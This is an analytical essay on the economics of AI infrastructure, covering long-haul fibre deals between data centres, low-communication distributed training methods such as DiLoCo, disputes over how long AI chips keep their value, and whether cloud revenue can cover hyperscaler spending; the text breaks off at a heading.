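Dedicated fibre connects Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are about 700 miles apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the company chose distant sites because it couldn't easily get enough land and power in one place. It plans to connect more sites later. Microsoft says the network has 120,000 fibre miles. Its *Infinite scale* calls this fibre new, but *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says Microsoft bought some of the cables years ago and repurposed them.

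Light takes about 5.6 milliseconds to cover the 700 miles one way, at five microseconds a kilometre. Real cables bend around towns and rivers, which adds a little.

Sending the data takes much longer. In the simplest way of sharing a training run, each site holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. After every step, the sites exchange their proposed changes to the model and combine them. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, each site's changes come to 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. A link carrying 100 terabits a second would take 0.16 seconds to send them, almost 30 times as long as light takes to make the trip. Glenn K. Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, quotes a Microsoft statement that the network supports up to 400 terabits a second, which would cut the time to 0.04 seconds.

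Whether 0.16 seconds matters depends on how long each step takes. If a step takes five seconds, the exchange adds about 3% to the time. If a step takes half a second, the chips would spend about a quarter of their time waiting, unless they could keep working while the data travelled.

A link of 100 terabits a second between sites, shared among 200,000 chips, gives each chip 0.5 gigabits a second, 1/1,600 of the 800 gigabits a second that a Fairwater chip has within its own site. This is a good reason to split the training text between sites and keep each copy of the model within one site. *PowerScale* (2026), a paper on training across distant sites, describes Microsoft as splitting the model itself. Microsoft's own account, in which each GPU takes a slice of the training data and then shares its results, fits the simpler method of splitting the text at least as well.

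Such a link also needs little fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes that one pair of strands can carry 64 wavelengths of light at 800 gigabits a second each, or about 51 terabits a second. Two pairs would carry about 100 terabits a second, and eight would carry about 400. Over 700 miles, the 16 strands in eight pairs come to 11,200 fibre miles, less than a tenth of the 120,000 that Microsoft counts. Microsoft's total is under 1% of the 15 million fibre miles in Zayo's project.

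Epoch AI also worked through an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites and 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, and the sites must finish exchanging data at each step within a quarter of a second so that training takes at most 5% longer. That requires about 120 fibre pairs. Installation costs $53,000 a kilometre, the fibre and its casing add $6,700 a kilometre, and with the switches the network comes to $410 million. The data centres would cost about $90 billion and the racks $150 billion. Even at five times Epoch AI's estimate, the network would be under 1% of the total cost.

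Nvidia has tested training across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart with a 340-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer one large campus when they can get the power, because training across sites is harder to engineer and can fail in more ways.

### Training with fewer exchanges

Researchers have also found ways for the sites to exchange data far less often. The best known is DiLoCo, which a Google DeepMind team published in 2023. Each site starts with the same model, trains its copy alone for, say, 100 steps, and then sends only the overall change in its parameters to a central computer. That computer averages the changes from all the sites and updates the shared model, which the sites download before starting again. Exchanging data once every 100 steps instead of at every step cuts the traffic about a hundredfold.

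But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and small experiments have given mixed results on how much this harms the model. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compared the methods by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word (lower is better). With two machines, perplexity was 34.1 when they exchanged data at every step, 35.4 with DiLoCo exchanges every 128 steps, and 36.4 with exchanges every 512. With four machines, however, DiLoCo with exchanges every 128 steps did slightly better than exchanging at every step.

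*AutoLoCo* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the timing of data exchanges during training, which cut the number of exchanges from DiLoCo's 100 to 73. The loss was 2.784, compared with 2.802 for DiLoCo and 2.723 for constant exchange. By the 2020 scaling law, a company would need about 55% more computing to close the 2.2% gap with constant exchange. Joining two equal sites this way would double its computing, leaving it with the equivalent of roughly 30% more than a single site with constant exchange.

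*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a worse trade-off. The researchers trained a small model across three supercomputers, which spent only 6% of their time exchanging data because they did so every 1,000 steps. Perplexity ended at 34.7, against 28.2 for a single-site run. By the same scaling law, making up that difference would take over three times the computing, so three sites would achieve about as much as one. The paper describes the method's value as "operational rather than competitive". The scaling-law conversions are rough, since the law dates from 2020 and these models are small.

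The most encouraging results come from Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), in which each group of chips keeps training without waiting for the others. The groups send the model in 24 pieces, one per step, which needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of constant exchange. A model with five billion parameters trained this way averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. The method also matched ordinary training at nine billion parameters.

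Training in independent groups also loses less time to chip failures. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average. With eight independent groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that continues on fewer chips after a failure and expands again when they recover. That advantage would also apply within a single campus, so a company might adopt the method without linking two cities.

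Nobody has published a comparable test on a model close to a trillion parameters. Douillard and colleagues think the method does relatively better as models grow, but their largest model has less than a hundredth as many parameters. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) adds that most earlier studies compared only the loss, and that researchers know much less about how the finished models perform on later tasks.

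Companies can also send each number less precisely. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated a 1,000-kilometre link and found that sending 5 bits per value instead of 16 triples the number of updates each colour of light can carry. Training also tolerated missing 2% of the exchanges, whereas telecom engineers design links to work 99.999% of the time, but relaxing that standard added only 6% to capacity. Reddy measured these tolerances on a toy model with 22,000 parameters, and the language-model runs covered only early training, so a large run could need more precision and reliability in its later stages.

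The table shows how much traffic one training run would send each way between two sites. It assumes a trillion-parameter model, five-second steps, and a data exchange that runs while the chips work.

| Method | Traffic each way | Share of one fibre pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange every step, 16 bits per value | 3.2 terabits a second | 6% |
| Exchange every step, about 5 bits per value | 1 terabit a second | 2% |
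| A hundredth of the traffic, 16 bits per value | 32 gigabits a second | 0.06% |

Zayo is putting at least 1,728 strands, or 864 pairs, into its popular routes. One training run of this size would use at most 6% of one pair, or slightly more than one pair if an exchange had to finish in a quarter of a second. Even Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would use only about 14% of an 864-pair cable.

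Companies might link more sites if training required them to exchange less data, but they would need around a hundred times as many linked runs to offset a hundredfold reduction. They are also unlikely to use the public internet instead of dedicated fibre. Epoch AI found that training over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year but is unlikely to match the leading labs' computing this decade.

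Most of the new long-haul fibre therefore has to make its money from something else, such as copying training data, moving customers' files between clouds, and carrying questions to the models and answers back. AI traffic on Lumen's internet backbone has grown more than 1,000% since April 2026, but it is still a small share of the total, which has grown 20% since the start of the year. These figures exclude the private networks Lumen builds for AI companies, so they may understate those companies' use of fibre. Lumen expects the biggest AI opportunity to be traffic between data centres, but *Criss-cross comms* (Blackman, 2026) reports that the future balance between this and traffic to and from users is unresolved.

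Companies also have good reasons to buy some fibre as insurance, beyond what traffic alone would justify. A company that relies on a link wants a second path in case a digger cuts the cable, and a hyperscaler that controls its own strands can add capacity without asking anyone.

### Who has signed what

The table lists the main American fibre agreements. Some are for buying glass, and others are for using someone else's network.

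| Companies | Date | Terms | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corning and Meta | January 2026 | Up to $6 billion over several years | Meta's data centres |
| Corning and Nvidia | May 2026 | $500 million from Nvidia towards three factories | AI data centres |
| Corning and Amazon | June 2026 | Multibillion-dollar, exact sum undisclosed | Amazon's data centres |
| Corning and Verizon | September 2026 | More than 80 million fibre miles, 2027–2032 | Verizon's network |
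| Corning and AT&T | September 2026 | More than $3 billion over several years | AT&T's network |
| Verizon and Google | July 2026 | More than $1 billion | Links between Google's data centres |
| Lumen and various customers | Total at November 2026 | More than $13.5 billion | Private networks |
| Zayo and Nvidia | 2026, with routes due from 2027 to 2030 | More than 8,000 route miles, price undisclosed | Long-haul routes for AI |

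The company whose data travels over a long-haul cable often doesn't own the cable. Under the July agreement, Google's data centres will use Verizon's dark fibre, according to PYMNTS's *Verizon Lands $1 Billion Google Deal as AI Infrastructure Demand Soars* (2026). Verizon's chief executive, Dan Schulman, expects several similar deals by the end of 2026, worth "multiple billions of dollars in revenue" over the next several years. Lumen, whose customers include Anthropic, builds private networks for hyperscalers and AI companies. Zayo owns its routes, and Nvidia is the anchor customer, the large early buyer whose commitment makes a project worth starting. Nvidia is also leasing fibre on eight other Zayo routes that already have enough strands.

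Buyers of fibre are increasingly helping to pay for the factories that make it. Meta is helping to fund a Corning cable plant in Hickory, North Carolina, and will be its anchor customer, and Nvidia's $500 million goes towards new plants in North Carolina and Texas. IEEE ComSoc's *Amazon and Corning in Multi-Billion-Dollar Fiber Infrastructure Deal in North Carolina* describes such buyers as underwriting Corning's expansion in return for preferential access to its output. This shifts some of the risk from Corning to its customers, though how much depends on the contracts. The "up to $6 billion" in Corning's (2026) announcement with Meta is a ceiling, and investors cannot infer the minimum from it.

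It is harder to tell who is paying in advance for the long-haul routes. Fierce Network's *Zayo confirms Nvidia as its new 'monster' customer* reports that Zayo declined to say how much Nvidia is investing in them, but said it is laying more fibre than Nvidia needs and that Nvidia wanted enough for other companies. Nvidia's interest is fairly clear, because better-connected data centres can use more of its chips. Zayo has to find customers for the remaining strands.

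### The shortage of fibre

Buyers are signing long contracts partly because they worry about running out of fibre. Verizon said of its agreement with Corning that an undertaking of that size needs "absolute supply chain certainty" (Broadband Breakfast, *Verizon, Corning Ink Multibillion-Dollar Fiber Deal*, 2026). Three weeks later AT&T signed a $3 billion contract with Corning, and the companies disclosed few other terms (Neenan, *AT&T, Corning Reach $3 Billion Fiber Deal*, 2026). Zayo has also secured supplies.

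Evidence of a shortage is clearest for ribbon cable, which packs many strands together. Cheri Beranek, who runs the fibre equipment maker Clearfield, told Fierce Network that anything above 432 strands was hard to get. Long-haul builders want cables with four times as many strands. IEEE ComSoc warns that telecom companies without large contracts may have to wait while hyperscalers take the available supply, and that this could delay rural broadband projects that depend on federal money.

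Such shortages can lead buyers to order more than they need, as they can with computing capacity, and the new factories may open just as the rush ends. Nvidia's agreement alone will raise Corning's American fibre output by more than 50%, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Corning and Amazon Strike Multibillion Dollar Deal* (2026). Verizon's order runs to 2032, which gives Corning some protection. Corning's cables for use inside data centres are more exposed, because demand would fall almost as soon as companies stopped installing chips.

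### Do new long-haul routes pay?

Lumen's finance chief, Chris Stansbury, told Fierce Network that "the economics stink" for a new route. He said Lumen had stepped away from several deals because the returns to shareholders would be awful. Days later Bill Long, Zayo's product and strategy chief, defended the Nvidia project as "good business with an attractive return profile". He said Zayo had spent more than two years choosing routes based on where power was available and where companies would therefore build data centres.

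Both could be right, because the return depends mostly on how many customers share a route. Digging the trench costs the same for one customer as for five. A new 700-mile route costs about $67 million at Epoch AI's prices. If we round that to $70 million and each large customer pays $50 million for its strands, the owner loses $20 million with one customer and makes $30 million with two, ignoring running costs and interest. Long's case depends on selling bulk fibre to several customers along each corridor. Stansbury makes a similar exception for the new route Lumen is building from Seattle to Minneapolis, whose economics he says are very good because an unnamed partner is sharing it.

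Lumen also has less need for new routes, because many of its existing ones have spare conduits, the buried pipes that hold cable. Optics & Photonics News reports the company's claim that these let it install new fibre quickly. Lumen can therefore plan to expand from 17 million intercity fibre miles at the end of 2025 to 58 million by 2031, as Lumen (2026) told investors, while turning down projects that need new trenches. Stansbury also has a reason to talk down new routes, since they would compete with Lumen's. Zayo's executives have an equal reason to praise them, and neither company has published the return on any route.

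Lumen's results don't settle the argument. Its total revenue fell 12% to $2.72 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Narcisi, 2026, *Lumen CEO*). This overstates its weakness, because Lumen had sold its home-fibre business to AT&T. Revenue in its business division fell 4%, and about 70% of the total fall came from outside that division. The division's newer services, which Lumen calls strategic, grew 10%, while its older ones shrank 8%.

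Lumen's $13.5 billion of private network contracts is also small compared with its revenue when spread over the life of the contracts. If Lumen earned the money evenly over 20 years (a guess, since contract lengths vary), it would add about $170 million a quarter, or 6% of current revenue. New contracts have also slowed. Lumen had signed nearly $13 billion by February 2026 and added $700 million in the third quarter, so it must have signed very little in between. Customers may have bought most of what they need for now, or they may be going to Zayo and Verizon.

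### Could there be too much fibre?

Fibre is less risky than chips for the companies that use it. Microsoft is putting cables it bought years ago into its newest AI network, which it could hardly do with old accelerators. Fibre also costs little compared with the sites it connects. If a hyperscaler paid $67 million for a 700-mile route and never used it, it would lose about 0.2% of the price of one gigawatt campus.

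The network owners face a much bigger risk, because fibre is their business. They can limit it by building in stages. Zayo's CEO, Steve Smith, told Fierce Network that the company's routes could eventually hold about 20,000 strands, but that it buries empty conduits and fills them over time. If demand falls short, Zayo will have wasted money on digging but not on most of the fibre.

Better equipment at the ends of a cable lets its owner sell more capacity without digging, but it also lets customers carry more traffic on the strands they already have, so they need fewer new ones. These effects may be smaller than they were for the fibre laid in the 1990s, because equipment is now closer to its physical limits. In Reddy's simulation of a 1,000-kilometre link, current equipment gets about two-thirds of the theoretical maximum out of each colour of light, so better coding could add at most about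 50%. If traffic grows by much more than that, companies will have to light more strands or use more colours.

Location is the hardest risk to manage. A new route earns little if the campus at one end never opens, and the owner can't move it. Zayo chose its corridors by predicting where companies would build, and its last routes aren't due until 2030. The six entirely new routes carry most of this risk, because along the corridors Zayo already serves, other customers are more likely to want the strands if an AI company drops out. Signing a second large customer on those six routes before they open would be good evidence that Long is right about the returns.

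## How long AI chips keep their value

Fibre can lie unused in the ground for years and still be worth lighting, but AI chips lose value quickly because faster ones keep arriving. Computers account for most of the cost of a gigawatt campus, so whether the campus pays for itself depends heavily on how long its chips earn revenue.

Under American accounting rules, a chip's useful life can differ from its economic life, the number of years for which it earns more than it costs to run. Usvyatsky (2025) explains in *Depreciation of GPUs* that useful life is a company's estimate of how long an asset will benefit it. Two companies with the same model of chip can therefore choose different figures and both follow the rules.

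### How a wrong lifetime stays hidden

Most large buyers use straight-line depreciation, which charges an equal share of the cost each year. Servers that cost $100 billion reduce profit by $16.7 billion a year if depreciated over six years, or by $33.3 billion a year over three. If they bring in $40 billion a year after electricity and staff, the owner reports a yearly profit of $23.3 billion on the six-year schedule and $6.7 billion on the three-year one, though the cash is the same. If the servers stop earning after three years, an owner on the six-year schedule still has $50 billion of their cost on its books.

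That leftover cost is easy to miss while spending is growing. Suppose a company's spending on servers rises by 50% a year until it reaches $100 billion, then stays there. The servers last three years, but the company depreciates them over six. In the year spending reaches $100 billion, it reports $46 billion of depreciation, instead of the $70 billion it would report using three-year lives. Only $10 billion of the $46 billion is for servers that have already stopped earning. Over the next five years, depreciation climbs to $100 billion, and by then half of it is for servers that have stopped earning. With three-year lives, depreciation would also have reached $100 billion, but sooner. Assuming too long a life therefore overstates profits while spending grows, and much of the postponed cost is charged after the growth stops.

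Companies must write equipment down when they expect it to bring in less cash than its remaining book value. But Rajgopal (2026) notes in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that they usually apply this test to groups of assets, so profitable new chips can hide losses on old ones in the same group.

Depreciation also doesn't begin until a company starts using an asset. At the end of 2025, Amazon (2026) had $71.7 billion of unfinished assets and Meta (2026) had $50.5 billion. Alphabet had $78.6 billion, according to edgar.tools (2026), a site that republishes company filings. These totals include buildings as well as computers, and none of the combined $200 billion had yet reduced profits.

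Depreciation charges are already rising quickly. AWS's rose 66% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its revenue rose 28%. Microsoft's rose from $22.0 billion to $34.3 billion in the year to June 2026. Forecasts reported by Calcalist suggest the four hyperscalers' depreciation could exceed $430 billion a year within five years.

### What the companies assume

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft each raised the estimated useful life of their servers from three years to four in 2020 or 2021. The table shows what the main companies have done since. Most of the figures come from Parker's *The Useful Life Question*, Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* and Sean's *GPU Depreciation Explained* (2026).

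| Company | Took effect | Server life, in years | Effect in the first year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | January 2022 | 4 to 5 | $3.6 billion less depreciation |
| Meta | Spring 2022 | 4 to 4.5, and later to 5 | – |
| Microsoft | July 2022 | 4 to 6 | $3.7 billion more operating income (forecast) |
| Alphabet | January 2023 | 4 to 6 | $3.9 billion less depreciation |
| CoreWeave | January 2023 | 5 to 6 | $20 million lower expenses |
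| Amazon | January 2024 | 5 to 6 | $3.2 billion less depreciation |
| Amazon | January 2025 | 6 to 5, for some equipment | $1.4 billion more depreciation |
| Meta | January 2025 | 5 to 5.5, for most equipment | $2.9 billion less depreciation |

In their latest annual reports, Amazon gives a useful life of five to six years, Meta five to 5.5, CoreWeave six and Alphabet generally six. Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* puts Microsoft's range for servers and network equipment at two to six years, which is too wide to show what the company assumes for accelerators. Oracle's *Organization and Significant Accounting Policies* (2026) is vaguer still, giving one to 40 years for everything from computers to buildings, though press summaries put its servers at six.

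None of these companies states a separate life for GPUs. Usvyatsky points out that they lengthened the lives they assumed for servers when many of their data centres ran mostly on ordinary processors, then kept the same figures as AI machines became a larger share of their servers. She thinks the companies still using six years for GPUs will follow Amazon and shorten that estimate.

Amazon shortened the useful lives of some equipment in 2025 because of the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI, according to its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. It had also decided to retire some equipment early, which cost about $920 million in late 2024 and, according to Behind the Balance Sheet, was due to cost another $0.6 billion in 2025. Meta extended the useful lives of its servers on the same day Amazon shortened some of its own. That added $2.59 billion to Meta's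 2025 profit, or $1.00 a share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

Parker, who runs the investment firm Buxton Helmsley, concludes that the gap between the two companies' estimates reflects how flexible such estimates are, not any difference in economics. He may be going too far, because Amazon rents machines to customers who can ask for the newest chip, while Meta mostly runs its own software and can move an old chip to less demanding work. Both estimates could be honest, but investors can't check either one without knowing how many chips of each age the companies own and what those chips are used for.

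### Burry's $176 billion and the replies

In November 2025 Michael Burry estimated that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle would together understate their depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. He expected this to overstate Oracle's 2028 earnings by 26.9% and Meta's by 20.8%. The companies' accounts spread the cost of AI hardware over four to six years, but Burry used two to three because he thinks Nvidia releases new chips so often that the hardware is replaced that quickly.

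Parker declines to endorse the figure without a model that tracks each company's purchases by year. The assumption about chip life matters more than the exact total, which is out of date because the companies now spend much more. If 60% of the four hyperscalers' 2026 capex goes to servers and networking equipment, they will spend about $440 billion on it. Depreciating that equipment over three years instead of six would add $73 billion a year to depreciation, so the extra depreciation on 2026 purchases alone would reach Burry's total in under two and a half years. Lower depreciation on servers more than three years old would offset part of this.

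An old chip can keep earning revenue after a new one comes out, so Nvidia's release schedule is weak evidence of how long chips stay economically useful. Critics have a stronger argument when they question whether old chips earn enough. Fortune (2026) quotes one critic, Brightman, who considers an asset obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its yearly depreciation and the cost of the capital tied up in it. He thinks AI hardware reaches that point well before the end of its five- or six-year depreciation period.

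Nvidia answered Burry in a memo to analysts, saying that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years, based on how long they have seen chips last and how heavily they use them. This argument relies on the accounts that Burry was disputing. CoreWeave offered better evidence. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told CNBC that month that customers had booked all of the company's A100 chips, a 2020 model, and that when a contract for some H100s ended, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95% of the original price.

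Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote in an August 2026 essay on Nvidia's blog that customers are still signing multi-year deals for the A100, stretching its economic life towards a decade. He credited Nvidia's software with making installed chips more productive as they age, and said a chip one customer gives up can go to another because every major cloud uses the same designs. He was also announcing partnerships meant to raise over $500 billion from outside investors. In some of those deals, Nvidia may support the chips' later value, for up to 25% of the project. Nvidia would then bear some of the loss if its claim proved wrong, but the offer also suggests that investors didn't want to rely on the claim alone.

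Satya Nadella made the same point about software in November 2026. Microsoft and CoreWeave report higher profits if their chips last longer, and Nvidia sells more chips.

An old chip can also stay in use without ever earning back its price. If an A100 and its share of the server and cooling draw 0.8 kilowatts, the electricity costs 12 cents an hour at Bernstein's 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, so its owner will keep it running even for a very low rent. Rajgopal similarly writes that the fact that old chips still work proves neither that the accounting is right nor that the investment earns enough. He adds that a company that replaces its chips quickly hasn't shown that the old ones are worthless, since someone else may buy them.

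### The rent a chip has to earn

A simple formula gives the hourly rent at which a chip pays for itself:

rent = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L) ÷ (8,760 × utilisation) + running costs per hour

The part before the division sign is the equal yearly payment that would repay a loan of the chip's cost over L years at interest rate r. Utilisation is the share of the year's 8,760 hours that a customer pays for. L is the number of years the chip earns income, so changing its useful life in the accounts does not change the rent it needs.

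An owner who spends $50,000 on an accelerator, including its share of the server, needs $13,190 a year to recover the cost over five years with a 10% return. At 70% utilisation, the owner sells 6,132 hours a year and needs $2.15 an hour, before running costs. The table gives the hourly figure for other cases.

| Years the chip earns | 70% of hours rented | 40% of hours rented |
| --- | --- | --- |
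| 2 | $4.70 | $8.22 |
| 3 | $3.28 | $5.74 |
| 5 | $2.15 | $3.76 |
| 6 | $1.87 | $3.28 |

A chip that lasts six years but sits idle 60% of the time must earn the same rent per hour of use to break even as one that lasts three years and sits idle 30% of the time. Long contracts can therefore make up for a short chip life, but a longer life is of little use to an owner without customers.

Newer chips cost more. By Bernstein's figures, the computing hardware in a Rubin campus costs about $105,000 per accelerator, which raises the five-year rent at 70% utilisation to $4.50. A Rubin chip does far more work per hour, so customers may well pay that, but its owner has more to lose if they don't.

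The formula assumes a constant rent, which favours the owner. If the rent falls by 20% a year, the $50,000 chip has to start at $3.07 an hour to pay back over five years, and by the fifth year it earns $1.26. On the other hand, the formula leaves out resale value. An owner who sold the chip for $20,000 after three years would need $2.29 an hour instead of $3.28. Replacing chips every three years, as Burry expects, costs much less if there are buyers for the old ones.

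Physical failure matters less than either of these. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and traced 220 of them to faulty GPUs or their memory. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would be affected in a year, though some probably needed only a restart or a repair. Even if 9% of chips failed permanently every year, the five-year rent would rise only from $2.15 to $2.53. Failure rates also vary between owners. Usvyatsky notes that constant training may wear chips out faster than inference, and that stable temperatures help them last.

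### Testing both sides against prices

The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to Nvidia. The median on-demand price went from about $2.00 to $2.70 by June. Nvidia chose those dates, but Sing Tao Daily's figures also show a steep rise. Burry's range of two to three years was too short for this chip, at least, because the H100 dates from 2022 and the earliest ones were already older than that.

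Higher rents don't necessarily mean the owners did well. Suppose an H100 cost $50,000 including its share of the server, and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, which costs 21 cents an hour. Over five years at 70% utilisation, its owner would need $2.36 for each hour rented. The March 2026 rent is almost exactly that, but the October 2025 rent is well below it. An owner who had charged more when the chip was new could accept less later, and one whose tenant paid for every hour would need only about $1.72.

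Newer chips did much better. Nvidia reports cloud rents of $5.30 to $7.05 an hour for its Blackwell-generation B200. At $5.30, a $50,000 accelerator rented for 70% of its hours would earn back its cost and a 10% return within two years, after electricity. For owners who locked in those rents, the dispute over three or six years hardly matters. Rents for some Blackwell chips have fallen since mid-October, so later buyers may not do as well.

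Resale prices support Burry less than they first seem to. In a summary of her analysis for National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), Usvyatsky cites a Wall Street Journal report that H100 systems sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. Depreciating a chip evenly over six years would leave it at half its cost after three years, compared with 40% over five years and nothing over three. The longer schedules therefore fit better, unless used H100s sold for far less than half the price of new ones.

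Resale prices suggest that chips lose value faster at first than straight-line depreciation assumes. Usvyatsky says that a method with larger charges in the early years, which accounting rules allow, might describe them better. But few people trade used AI chips, and Rajgopal warns that shortages and gluts can push their prices far up or down.

#### What newer chips do to older ones

New chips do more work for the same electricity, which lowers what a customer will pay for an old one. The saving on electricity is small when power is plentiful. Suppose a B200 draws 2 kilowatts with its share of the server and does 2.3 times as much work as an H100, roughly the ratio of their rents. It then needs about 0.9 kilowatts to do the work of one H100, which draws 1.4, and this saves 8 cents an hour.

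Electricity matters more when a site has no spare power, because an old chip then uses power that a new one could use. At $2.70 an hour, an H100 earns $1.93 for each kilowatt it uses. A B200 that rents for $6.20 an hour and costs $2.15 an hour to pay off leaves $2.03 per kilowatt, so at these prices replacing the H100 is barely worthwhile. At the October 2025 on-demand rent of $2.00, the H100 would earn only $1.43 per kilowatt, and its owner should replace it even though it still makes money. A power shortage can therefore end an old chip's economic life early, even if the chip still works and has customers.

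#### How much the shortage helps

If new chips became plentiful, competition would push their rents towards the cost of supplying them. For a B200 bought at $50,000, that cost is about $2.45 an hour including electricity, less than half its mid-2026 rent. If a B200 does 2.3 times the work of an H100, the H100 would then rent for about $1.07 an hour. On this estimate, about 60% of the $2.70 an hour that customers paid for an H100 in June 2026 came from the shortage.

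The estimate depends on the assumed price of a B200 and could easily be off by a third. But it shows that old chips could stay in use even if rents fell by more than half, since a rent of $1.07 is still five times the cost of an H100's electricity. Huang could then truthfully say that customers were using ten-year-old chips, and Brightman that most of them had never paid for themselves.

Shortages also affect how long companies keep ordinary servers. Meta has extended the life of some of its non-AI servers to seven years because memory chips were scarce, so the longer life is weak evidence of how long those servers would be worth keeping in a normal market.

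Rents in 2025 and 2026 show that the A100 and H100 earned money for longer than Burry's range allows, but they don't show whether chips bought in 2026 will do the same. Old chips have stayed in use partly because they are a small share of the total. If the world's AI computing triples each year, the chips added in one year make up two-thirds of the total at the end of that year and less than 1% four years later. A few customers with undemanding work can then keep them all busy. If growth stopped after 2026, that year's chips would still be two-thirds of the total in 2030, and their owners would be competing mainly with each other. The long chip lives that companies assume in their accounts, and the low depreciation that results, are therefore easier to defend while the industry is growing fast.

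The first good test should come in 2027, when a great deal of new capacity is due to open and customers who signed one-year H100 contracts at $2.35 an hour in March 2026 will decide whether to renew. If the H100 still rents for more than $2 an hour after most of that capacity is running, a six-year life will look reasonable. If the rent drops towards $1, companies that depreciate their GPUs over six years will find it hard to avoid shortening that period.

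## Whether paying demand can cover the cost

In 2026 an AI chip that stayed rented could often earn back its cost, but rents depended partly on a shortage. Whether customers can repay all chip buyers depends on how their total spending compares with the industry's total costs.

### The revenue that one year's spending requires

Wang and Chen's test is that yearly revenue must cover depreciation, running costs and a return on the money invested. It can be applied to the $730 billion that the four hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026, the midpoint of their forecasts. Suppose all four divide their spending as Alphabet does, with 65% for servers and networking and 35% for data centres. Suppose also that servers last six years, buildings last 20, and investors want 10% a year before tax.

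| Cost in the first full year, in billions of dollars | Six-year servers | Three-year servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depreciation on $475 billion of servers and networking | 79 | 158 |
| Depreciation on $255 billion of buildings | 13 | 13 |
| 10% return on $730 billion | 73 | 73 |
| Total before running costs | 165 | 244 |

At Bernstein's figures, electricity would add about $24 billion if all the money went on AI campuses.

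*Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 75% of hyperscaler capex goes to AI. That would reduce the requirement to $124 billion if servers last six years, or $183 billion if they last three. The calculation leaves out staff, software and tax, and assumes that everything bought in 2026 starts operating on the same day.

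The requirement builds up from year to year. The 2026 equipment needs about $156 billion in its second year, slightly less than in its first because part of its cost has been recovered. If the four companies spend a trillion dollars in 2027, as Fitzgerald guesses, the equipment bought that year adds $226 billion, for a total of about $380 billion.

### Why estimates of the gap differ

Many estimates compare spending with revenue over the same period, which can overstate the shortfall. Gartner forecasts $7 trillion of infrastructure spending through 2030 and $3.6 trillion of related revenue, a difference of $3.4 trillion. But equipment bought in 2030 will have nearly all its working life ahead of it, so most of its cost belongs to later years.

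Suppose the industry spends $1.4 trillion a year for five years, and each year's equipment starts work the year after. Under the assumptions in the table, the costs due by the end of 2030 would be about $3.0 trillion if servers last six years and $4.1 trillion if they last three. The revenue Gartner forecasts would cover the first figure, though electricity would use up most of the surplus, and would fall well short of the second. Even if Gartner's forecast is right, whether the investment is reasonable or very bad therefore depends on the disputed question of how long the chips last.

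Goldman Sachs expects annual AI capex to rise from $765 billion in 2026 to about $1.6 trillion in 2031, according to Wang and Chen. If servers last six years, the industry would need roughly $1.4 trillion of revenue in 2032 to pay for those six years of spending. The three big cloud businesses (AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud) currently bring in about $440 billion a year from all their customers. Adding $1.4 trillion to that by 2032 would take growth of about 27% a year, the same as the average rate that S&P Global's *Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft charge ahead on AI capacity build-outs* (2025) gave for the three a year ago. They don't have to earn all of it, since Meta and others account for part of the spending, but they would have to keep up that pace for six years from a much larger base.

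### What the cloud companies earn now

Google Cloud's year-on-year revenue growth rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2026 to 82% in the second and 103% in the third, when revenue reached $30.7 billion. In the third quarter, Azure grew 48% to $33.2 billion and AWS grew 39% to $46 billion. The three companies' combined revenue was about $39 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025, or $157 billion higher at an annual rate.

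Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft spent about $307 billion on capex in 2025, based on the growth rate in S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026). If servers last six years, the companies need about $80 billion a year in revenue to cover that spending and the electricity, and their cloud revenue rose by roughly twice that. Their 2026 budgets are nearly twice as large, at about $590 billion, and would require about $150 billion a year. Another revenue increase like the last one would only just cover that, before staff costs. If servers last three years, the 2026 budgets would require about $215 billion a year.

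Profits are a stricter test because they are calculated after staff costs and depreciation of equipment in use. Google Cloud's operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion in a year, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Together with the rise at AWS, that is about $55 billion of extra operating profit a year. A 10% return on Alphabet and Amazon's total 2026 spending would be $42 billion. The two companies are therefore earning enough on past spending, but they need a second increase of that size to justify their 2026 spending.

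Meta has no comparable cloud business, so its share of the 2026 requirement, about $32 billion a year before running costs, has to come mostly from advertising and Muse.

#### How much of it comes from AI

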